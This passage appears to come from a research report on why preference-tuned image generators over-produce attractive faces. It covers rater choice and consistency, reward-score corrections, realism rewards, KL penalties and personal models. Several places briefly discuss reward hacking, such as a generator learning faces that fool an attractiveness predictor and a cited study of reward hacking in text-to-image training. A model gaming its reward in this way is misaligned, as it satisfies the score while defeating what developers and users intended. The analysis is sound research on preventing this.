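### Choosing different raters

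Many preference datasets come from narrow groups. Of the 57 people who worked on HPD v2, 50 were under about 35. Broadening the group would reduce the attractiveness bias only if the people added had different tastes. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared some of their AI researchers' ratings with those of college students and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.88. Those two groups probably have a lot in common, so we can't infer from this what a sample of the whole population would choose. But people share much of their taste in faces, so a broader pool would probably still favour attractive ones.

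Developers can also select raters for a particular kind of judgement. For HPDv3, developers chose raters who agreed with professional artists, and *HPSv3* reports that 9 to 19 raters judged each pair. The resulting reward model still favours attractive faces and did badly on deliberately unappealing pictures. A developer who wanted ordinary faces would need to select raters for that purpose, such as documentary photographers or people who cast crowd scenes.

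Which raters are suitable depends on why their opinion counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. Raters can extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to decide. They can give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or they can have the authority to decide how a system should behave, because they represent the public.

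Coyne writes about language models, but his distinction is useful for portraits too. Whether a hand has five fingers is a question of fact, so developers should want careful raters and can reasonably check whether they agree. How good-looking a person should be when the prompt doesn't specify is closer to a question for the public, so developers would need a representative sample and shouldn't treat disagreement as error. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the appropriate role for raters in each.

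ImageReward's developers did not separate the two kinds of question. They rejected applicants whose choices agreed too little with those of researchers and other annotators. This is a sensible way to test whether applicants can spot extra fingers, but it may also exclude people with unusual tastes. Wu and colleagues sometimes hired applicants with low agreement who could explain their choices.

A single reward model fitted to all the votes loses minority tastes, even if the raters are a representative sample. Fitting a separate model to each user avoids this. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does so for the 631 people with the most comparisons in Pick-a-Pic. This is possible because the dataset records who made each choice. Wu and colleagues did not keep those records for HPD v2. Personal reward models could help someone who often chooses plain faces, but they would give most other users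 even more of what they already like.

### Are the answers settled preferences?

In the ImageReward project, annotators agreed with each other on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of that disagreement could reflect real differences in taste. One person giving different answers to the same question is more worrying.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of ratings in the PRISM dataset in which the same person had judged nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. In about 20% of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

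They also used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

For 18.6% of the prompts, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report this gap between the halves as the shift caused by filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

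Some of the gap may also come from the way Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency. Someone who rates almost everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so people who see harm in nearly everything will look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would produce better reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers couldn't solve the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

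No one has shown that choices between faces are equally unstable, and it isn't obvious what filtering would do to the attractiveness bias. Random answers pull every result toward 50%. If a third of the votes in the running example were random, 65% of the rest would have to be for the better-looking face to produce the overall figure of 60%, so removing the random votes would make the bias stronger.

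The opposite could happen if people fall back on attractiveness when they see no difference in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a long line of research in which people form preferences on the spot from whatever stands out. Letting raters say that two images are equally good should reduce this. But Pick-a-Pic's users could already declare a tie, and PickScore still strongly favours attractive faces, so a tie option alone is not enough. To check how consistent the choices are, developers could show raters the same pair again a few days later with the images' positions swapped.

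Raters' working conditions might also matter. Some researchers have proposed that long periods of stressful or distressing work could shift many raters' choices in the same direction, so that pooling their votes would not cancel the shift. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not yet measured such an effect.

### What a pair of images can't show

Suppose an instruction stopped attractiveness from affecting raters' choices at all. If nothing else in the reward depended on attractiveness, tuning would leave plain faces as common as they were in the base model. If the base model had learned from flattering web photographs, the tuned model would still draw people who were too good-looking.

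Raters can't correct this by comparing two images, because they don't see how often each kind of face appears. In the running example, the base model draws two attractive faces in a row 4% of the time, and the version tuned at β = 0.1 does so 90% of the time. A rater who sees such a pair can't tell whether it is a coincidence or typical of the model. Even a rater who suspected it was typical couldn't use their vote to ask for more plain faces, because both faces in the pair are attractive.

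## What could models be trained toward instead?

Developers could correct reward models' scores, reward images for resembling photographs, keep the trained model closer to the base model, or let users choose the taste that a model follows. The choice depends on what a generator should draw. Published tests have mostly measured scores or photographic realism, so it isn't yet clear which option would bring back ordinary-looking people.

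### The case against one standard of beauty

Guo and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't tune image generators to one general standard of beauty. They accept that an average taste exists statistically, and that reward models which favour conventional pictures are working as designed. They object to this design because the average describes an abstract person whose tastes may match no actual user's, and because a model tuned to it can override what the user asked for.

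Their main argument is that an image generator is a creative tool, so it should carry out its user's intentions. They accept that a developer may follow general taste by default, but once a user asks for a bleak, ugly or frightening picture, they think the request should take priority over what most people would like.

They also worry about reducing something as complicated as beauty to a score. They borrow Nguyen's term "value capture" for cases where a simple number, such as a step count or grade average, replaces a richer goal. HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI pictures typically score 10 to 15, so training for a high score is clearly different from training for good art.

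Guo, Qian and colleagues also worry that users will adapt to the model, which they call "reversed alignment". Someone who keeps getting glossy pictures may come to see them as the correct result. In the poster for the paper, they describe how this could also happen to the public, as glossy pictures fill people's feeds, people come to expect them, and their votes then train the next model.

The argument about explicit requests has the best support, because researchers can measure how often a model fails to follow such requests. Reversed alignment is still a prediction, since Guo and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's taste changed. They also suggest that developers exclude disturbing pictures partly to protect their reputations. That is possible, but the way HPSv3's developers selected annotators would have narrowed the range of pictures the model scores highly, whatever their motives.

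One objection to Guo and colleagues' tests is that much of the "ugliness" in them is just poor technique. They reply that only a lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and that people use even blur deliberately to convey motion or emotion. For faces, whether an odd feature is a flaw depends on the request. A crooked nose is a success if the user asked for one, but misshapen irises are a mistake if the user asked only for a plain face. A good remedy would allow odd features that users request without rewarding ones they don't.

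The other objection is that a pleasing default suits most users. Guo and colleagues reply that developers shouldn't sacrifice minority tastes to please the majority, and don't have to, because Nano Banana and GPT-Image can make both conventional and unconventional pictures well. That answers the objection for explicit requests, but not for a prompt like "a cook" that doesn't mention looks, because Guo and colleagues accept that general taste may reasonably set the default. Any case for plainer faces there needs other grounds, such as accuracy or harm to the people who see the pictures.

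### Idealised faces and body image

Mannering and colleagues suggest that generators could spread a narrow ideal of beauty and make people less happy with their own looks. They cite reports of "Snapchat dysmorphia", in which patients seek cosmetic surgery to look like their filtered photos. They also cite research that links seeing attractive people on social media to being less satisfied with one's own body.

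The eight works they cite on this subject date from 2011 to 2022 and are about social media, selfies and beauty filters, so the evidence they offer about pictures from text-to-image generators is indirect. People might compare themselves less with a face they know is artificial, but they often can't tell, and a generated face in an advertisement may carry no label.

To test this more directly, researchers could show one group portraits from a base model and another group portraits of similar people from its tuned version, then ask both groups how they feel about their own appearance. They could also label the portraits as AI-generated for half of each group to see whether knowing this protects people.

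### Which people should a default match?

A default can be realistic only relative to some group of people. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers studying demographic fairness usually assume a known target, such as equal shares for each group, and that deliberately unconventional art has no such target. Faces fall between these two cases, because researchers could estimate how looks vary in a population, but developers would still have to choose the population.

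For the prompt "a cook", the target population could be everyone in the world, adults in the user's country, working cooks, or the cooks who appear in photographs. This choice could matter more than the training method. Under one scoring program in the audit by Alvero and colleagues, generated faces scored far above the Chicago Face Database but almost level with the MEBeauty photographs. A developer who aimed to match the Chicago database would have to make generated faces much plainer, while one who aimed to match MEBeauty could leave them almost unchanged.

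Developers would also have to match the range of looks within each age group and sex, not just the overall proportions. Otherwise, a generator could draw the right share of plain faces by making all its old people plain and all its young people beautiful, and an illustrator who needed a plain 25-year-old still couldn't get one. Matching each group takes far more data than matching the population as a whole.

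Even a perfect match would not determine which faces the public sees, because users may choose not to publish the ordinary faces a model generates. Suppose a generator produces attractive faces 10% of the time, average faces 60% and plain faces 30%, and users always publish the most attractive of four pictures. Only 0.8% of the published faces would be plain, and 34% would be attractive.

### Correcting the reward model's score

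Mannering and colleagues propose adjusting a reward model's scores after it has produced them. They want the score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it, and they want to change the scores as little as possible. Their method minimises:

L = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

S is the original score, Ŝ is the corrected score and A is the face's predicted attractiveness. The first term grows as the corrected scores move away from the originals. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when a face's attractiveness gives no information about its corrected score. Mutual information is the average, over all combinations of attractiveness and score, of the PMI measure that Taylor and colleagues used for captions. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts.

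The correction is linear. The corrected score is Ŝ = S + b₀A + b₁, where S is the reward model's original score and A is the attractiveness of the face. When a reward model favours attractive faces, b₀ is negative, so the correction subtracts points in proportion to attractiveness. b₁ is the same for every picture.

The researchers tested this on the 50,000 portraits from five generators that they had already scored. For each generator, they fitted the correction on 1,000 portraits and tested it on the other 9,000. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of generator and reward model, the average correlation fell from about 0.22 to 0.05, and the highest after correction was 0.11.

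Reducing the correlation between scores and attractiveness takes only a small change to the scores. A linear correction that lowers it from 0.33 to 0.09 leaves scores that still correlate at about 0.97 with the originals. The remaining bias depends partly on the chosen weight, λ. If scores and attractiveness follow bell curves, the λ that Mannering and colleagues used should remove about four-fifths of the correlation, close to what they found, and a larger λ would remove more.

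In the running example with β = 0.1, removing three-quarters of the reward for attractiveness would raise the share of outputs with plain faces from 0.03% to about 6%, compared with 20% for the base model.

However, Mannering and colleagues tested only the scores and did not report tuning a generator on the corrected scores. Training could expose weaknesses that don't show up in ordinary portraits. The correction also depends on an imperfect program for predicting attractiveness. With enough training, a generator could learn to draw faces that people find attractive but the program rates low, because those faces would keep their high scores and avoid the deduction.

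The correction may also reward real improvements too little. Repairing a misshapen eye makes a face more attractive, so the corrected score would reward the repair less than the original score did. Because the formula doesn't include the prompt, it deducts the same amount for a given face whether the user asked for a film star or an unattractive face. A developer would have to turn the correction off for requests that mention looks, or fit a different one for them.

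### Rewarding resemblance to photographs

Correcting the score would leave the base model's own bias in place. To remove that as well, a developer needs a reward that compares the model with real people:

r(x) = ln[p_real(x) / p₀(x)]

Here p_real(x) is how often a picture like *x* occurs among real photographs, and p₀(x) is how often the base model produces it. The reward is positive for pictures that the base model draws too rarely and negative for those it draws too often. In the formula for the ideal tuned model, with β = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm:

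p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · p_real(x)/p₀(x) = p_real(x)

So the tuned model would match the real distribution exactly. Suppose 10% of faces in the population are attractive, 60% average and 30% plain, while the base model generates 20%, 60% and 20%. The rewards are ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69, for attractive faces, zero for average faces and ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, for plain ones. With β = 1, training halves the share of attractive faces and multiplies the share of plain faces by 1.5, which gives the population's proportions.

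A developer can estimate this reward without knowing either probability, for example by training a discriminator to tell photographs from base-model pictures, using equal numbers of each. The best possible discriminator would give an attractive face a 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or one in three, chance of being a photograph. That is odds of 1 to 2, and the natural logarithm of 1/2 is −0.69, the same as the reward.

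DPO can do this without a separate judge. The developer pairs each photograph with a generated picture for the same caption and always records the photograph as the winner. The Bradley–Terry scores that best predict these results are the same log ratios, apart from a constant. DPO with β = 1 would therefore also train the model toward the real distribution, without asking anyone which picture they prefer.

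The choice of β matters more here than it might seem. If the developer estimates the reward once and then trains with a weaker KL penalty, the model overshoots:

| Model | Attractive | Average | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Base model | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Fixed reward, β = 2 | 14% | 61% | 25% |
| Fixed reward, β = 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Fixed reward, β = 0.5 | 4.5% | 54.5% | 41% |
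| Fixed reward, β = 0.1 | 0.002% | 5% | 95% |
| Judge retrained throughout, β = 0.1 | 11% | 60% | 29% |

At β = 0.1, the model draws almost nothing but plain faces, because the fixed reward still favours them after they have become too common. Retraining the judge on the model's current outputs prevents this. As the model approaches the real proportions, the judge finds less to object to and the reward shrinks towards zero. The model then settles at:

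p(x) ∝ p_real(x)^(1/(1+β)) · p₀(x)^(β/(1+β))

This is a compromise between the real distribution and the base model, and a weaker penalty now brings it closer to the real one.

### When the comparison goes wrong

These results assume that the judge estimates the ratio correctly. If it estimated that plain faces were three times as common in photographs as in the model's output, when the true ratio is 1.5, the tuned model would draw them 46% of the time even at β = 1. Very rare features are especially hard because the judge sees few examples of them and the generator can't earn a reward for a face it never draws.

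A more likely problem is that the judge learns to recognise something other than faces. If every generated portrait has unnaturally smooth skin, the judge can identify them all by their skin and ignore everything else. Plain and attractive faces then get the same score, and training improves the skin without changing the mix of faces. Developers could reduce this problem by passing the photographs through the generator's own image encoder and decoder, so that their texture is closer to that of the generated portraits, or by having the judge compare only measurements of facial shape.

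The judge also measures realism only against its collection of photographs. If those photographs come from stock agencies, a perfectly trained model will draw people like those in stock photography.

### Tests of realism rewards

*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used existing detectors of AI-generated images to tune FLUX.1-dev, an open generator. One detector is a vision-language model that looks for visible signs such as greasy skin and malformed hands. Another looks for unusual noise and frequency patterns. A separate score rewards matching the prompt, so that the generator can't become more realistic by ignoring it.

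In one test, GPT-5 compared each generated picture with a photograph for the same prompt and had to choose the more realistic one. A generator whose pictures were indistinguishable from photographs would win about half the time. A second test used a detector called Effort, which was not used in the training.

| Reward used to tune FLUX.1-dev | Wins against photographs | Effort's "real" score (0–100) |
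|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.9 |
| PickScore | 23.0% | 12.8 |
| HPSv2.1 | 19.1% | 11.5 |
| Detectors | 43.4% | 31.7 |

The detector reward did much better than either preference reward on both measures. The preference rewards also improved the win rate against photographs, but slightly lowered Effort's score, so it isn't clear that they made the pictures more realistic.

Ye and colleagues did not measure attractiveness. Detector tuning slightly raised the average HPSv2.1 score, from 31.2 to 31.9. Since HPSv2.1 strongly favours attractive faces, the rise gives no sign that the people in the images became plainer, though better skin texture could have hidden such a change. A realistic portrait of a fashion model can pass both detectors.

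RealGen also differs from the ideal method because its detectors were trained on collections of generated pictures rather than on FLUX.1-dev's current output, so their scores don't estimate how that model's proportions differ from reality. The detectors also stay fixed during training, so they can't correct the model if it overshoots. The 1,000 photographs in the benchmark come from the internet and free photography sites, which may select for attractive people.

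The researchers also trained a language model to rewrite prompts so that the pictures would pass the detectors. It learned to add descriptions of flaws and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". With the rewritten prompts, the win rate against photographs rose to 50.2%, while the HPSv2.1 score fell to 28.2. The score may have fallen partly because the people in the pictures are plainer, or only because the pictures look more like casual snapshots. Human ratings of the faces would show which explanation is right.

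*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the ideal method by updating the judge during training. One version starts with PickScore and retrains it whenever the generator's pictures score higher on average than a set of reference pictures. Another attaches a small classifier to DINO, a general image-recognition network, and trains the classifier to tell reference pictures from generated ones. *AdaGen* (2026) uses a similar adversarial reward, which needs no human preference data and, unlike FID, can score individual pictures.

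But the reference pictures that Mao and colleagues used in these experiments came from another generator, Qwen-Image, rather than from photographs. Mannering and colleagues list Qwen-Image among the preference-tuned models. Training against its pictures therefore moves the new model towards the way Qwen-Image depicts people, including any bias in it. In the main human evaluation, raters preferred the DINO-tuned model to its base version for aesthetics 72.4% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the people it depicted were more representative.

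### Separating prompt adherence from appeal

Many failures to draw requested plain faces happen because one score combines prompt adherence with appeal. A developer could keep them apart:

r(x) = m(x) + w · a(x)

Here m(x) measures how well the picture matches the prompt, a(x) measures its appeal, and w sets how much appeal counts. In the running example, the attractive face scores 0.8 higher on appeal than the plain one. When the prompt asks for a plain face, the plain one wins if its m(x) is more than 0.8w higher. A developer could go further and give no credit for appeal until a picture passes a check that it matches the prompt, which is roughly the opposite of the HPD v2 instructions.

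A low weight on appeal would help even when the prompt doesn't mention looks. All the faces then match the prompt equally well, so appeal still determines which ones the model favours, but dividing the reward for appeal by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. With w = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the example model would draw plain faces 13% of the time instead of 0.03%.

The adherence score has to respond strongly to what the user asked for. Including CLIP in DanceFlux's reward was not enough, perhaps because CLIP scores differed too little to outweigh the differences in HPSv2.1. Guo and colleagues also tested two generators tuned on prompt-following benchmarks instead of taste. These handled unappealing requests about as well as their base versions, so this kind of tuning seems to avoid most of the damage but not to improve results much.

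Developers could also score image fidelity separately. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes asking a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and using the probability of "no" as the reward. The method needs only a few labelled examples, which help to find a good wording for the question. None of the existing reward models in that study meaningfully raised this score during training. That suggests preference tuning doesn't reliably remove visible errors, although Mannering and colleagues saw fewer of them after tuning older, weaker generators.

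Rewarding a model for avoiding errors could still bring the bias back if the model that judges its images counts unusual features of real people, such as crooked teeth, scars and uneven eyes, as errors. Before using such a reward, a developer should check that it gives photographs of people with these features the same score as other photographs.

### Staying closer to the base model

A stronger KL penalty is the simplest way to keep more plain faces, since it needs no new data or reward model. It can still remove most malformed hands, because strong preferences keep more of their effect under a strong penalty than weak ones do. Suppose 20% of the base model's portraits have a malformed hand, and raters choose the correct hand 90% of the time. At β = 1, malformed hands fall to about 2.7%, while plain faces fall only from 20% to 13%. At β = 0.1, both almost disappear. If raters care much more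 about errors than about looks, much of the benefit of tuning may therefore come before most of the loss of variety as the penalty is relaxed.

That condition may not hold for every kind of error. If raters chose the correct hand only 60% of the time, no value of β could separate that preference from an equally strong preference for attractive faces. Mao and colleagues say that a KL penalty reduces reward hacking but limits optimisation and lowers performance, so they looked for an alternative. The penalty also cannot correct a bias the base model already has.

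### Personal models and a strength control

Developers could fit a reward model to each user instead of looking for a better standard for everyone. *Personalize at Test Time* does this for people who have made many comparisons. New users are harder to serve. After 100 choices between faces, the margin of error is still about ten percentage points, so even a 60% preference would be barely distinguishable from chance. Most people won't make that many choices before they want a picture, so a developer would have to start from everyone's average taste or that of similar users.

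A personal reward model can be as narrow as a general one. If a user prefers plain faces 60% of the time, a model tuned to that preference at β = 0.1 would produce them 95% of the time. The output would match the direction of the user's preference but greatly exaggerate its strength. Personalisation therefore also needs a suitable KL penalty, or some way for users to say how much variety they want.

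In their poster, Guo and colleagues call for a control that lets users set how strongly a model follows general preferences. In principle, a developer could blend the base model with the tuned one:

p_s(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(1−s) · p*(x)^s

The user gets the base model at s = 0 and the fully tuned model at s = 1. A diffusion model can approximate the values in between by mixing the two models' corrections at each denoising step, though running both models takes about twice the computation.

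The scale of such a control needs care. Setting s to one half has the same effect as doubling β, so if the fully tuned model used β = 0.1, the halfway point would match β = 0.2, where plain faces would make up only 1.2% of outputs. To get 13%, the user would have to turn the control down to one tenth. A developer could space the settings so that each step makes a similar visible difference.

If a single control governed both appeal and fidelity, turning down the appeal would also weaken the correction of errors. Separate controls would avoid this, provided the developer had trained on separate rewards. AttriCtrl, a system that Guo and colleagues describe, already lets users adjust attributes such as brightness and detail, but it doesn't cover deliberate ugliness. Users who never adjust the controls will still get the developer's default.

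### Training for a declared taste

A developer can also tune a model to particular people's taste and say openly whose it is, rather than try to represent everybody. Krea, which makes image-generation tools, did this with FLUX.1 Krea in 2025. According to Guo and colleagues, the Krea team found biases in popular aesthetic reward models and argued that averaging people's values produces compromises that satisfy nobody. The team tuned the model to their own preferences, partly to avoid the typical look of AI pictures.

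Ye and colleagues say that Krea combined a large, hand-picked set of high-quality pictures with a further round of preference tuning. They object that this is expensive and depends on the annotators' personal tastes. Krea intended that dependence, but it means another team using the same method could get a very different model.

In the RealGen tests, FLUX.1 Krea won 37.6% of comparisons with photographs, against 12.6% for FLUX.1-dev, even though its HPSv3 score was lower. Preference tuning can therefore accompany greater realism when the people choosing the pictures want realism. The two models started from different versions of FLUX, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Krea's tuning. It also doesn't include ratings of attractiveness.

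Krea released a successor, Krea 2, in 2026. Mannering and colleagues include its Turbo version among the preference-tuned models on the open-weight leaderboard, where it ranked eighth of 18 in August.

Users can choose between models more easily when developers state the taste each one was trained toward, and several models trained toward different tastes could together serve more people than one compromise model. But a small team may like striking faces as much as other raters do. A team that wanted its model to generate ordinary-looking people would have to choose a whole set of portraits, such as one whose range of looks matched a random sample of the public. It could then train the model to imitate that set.
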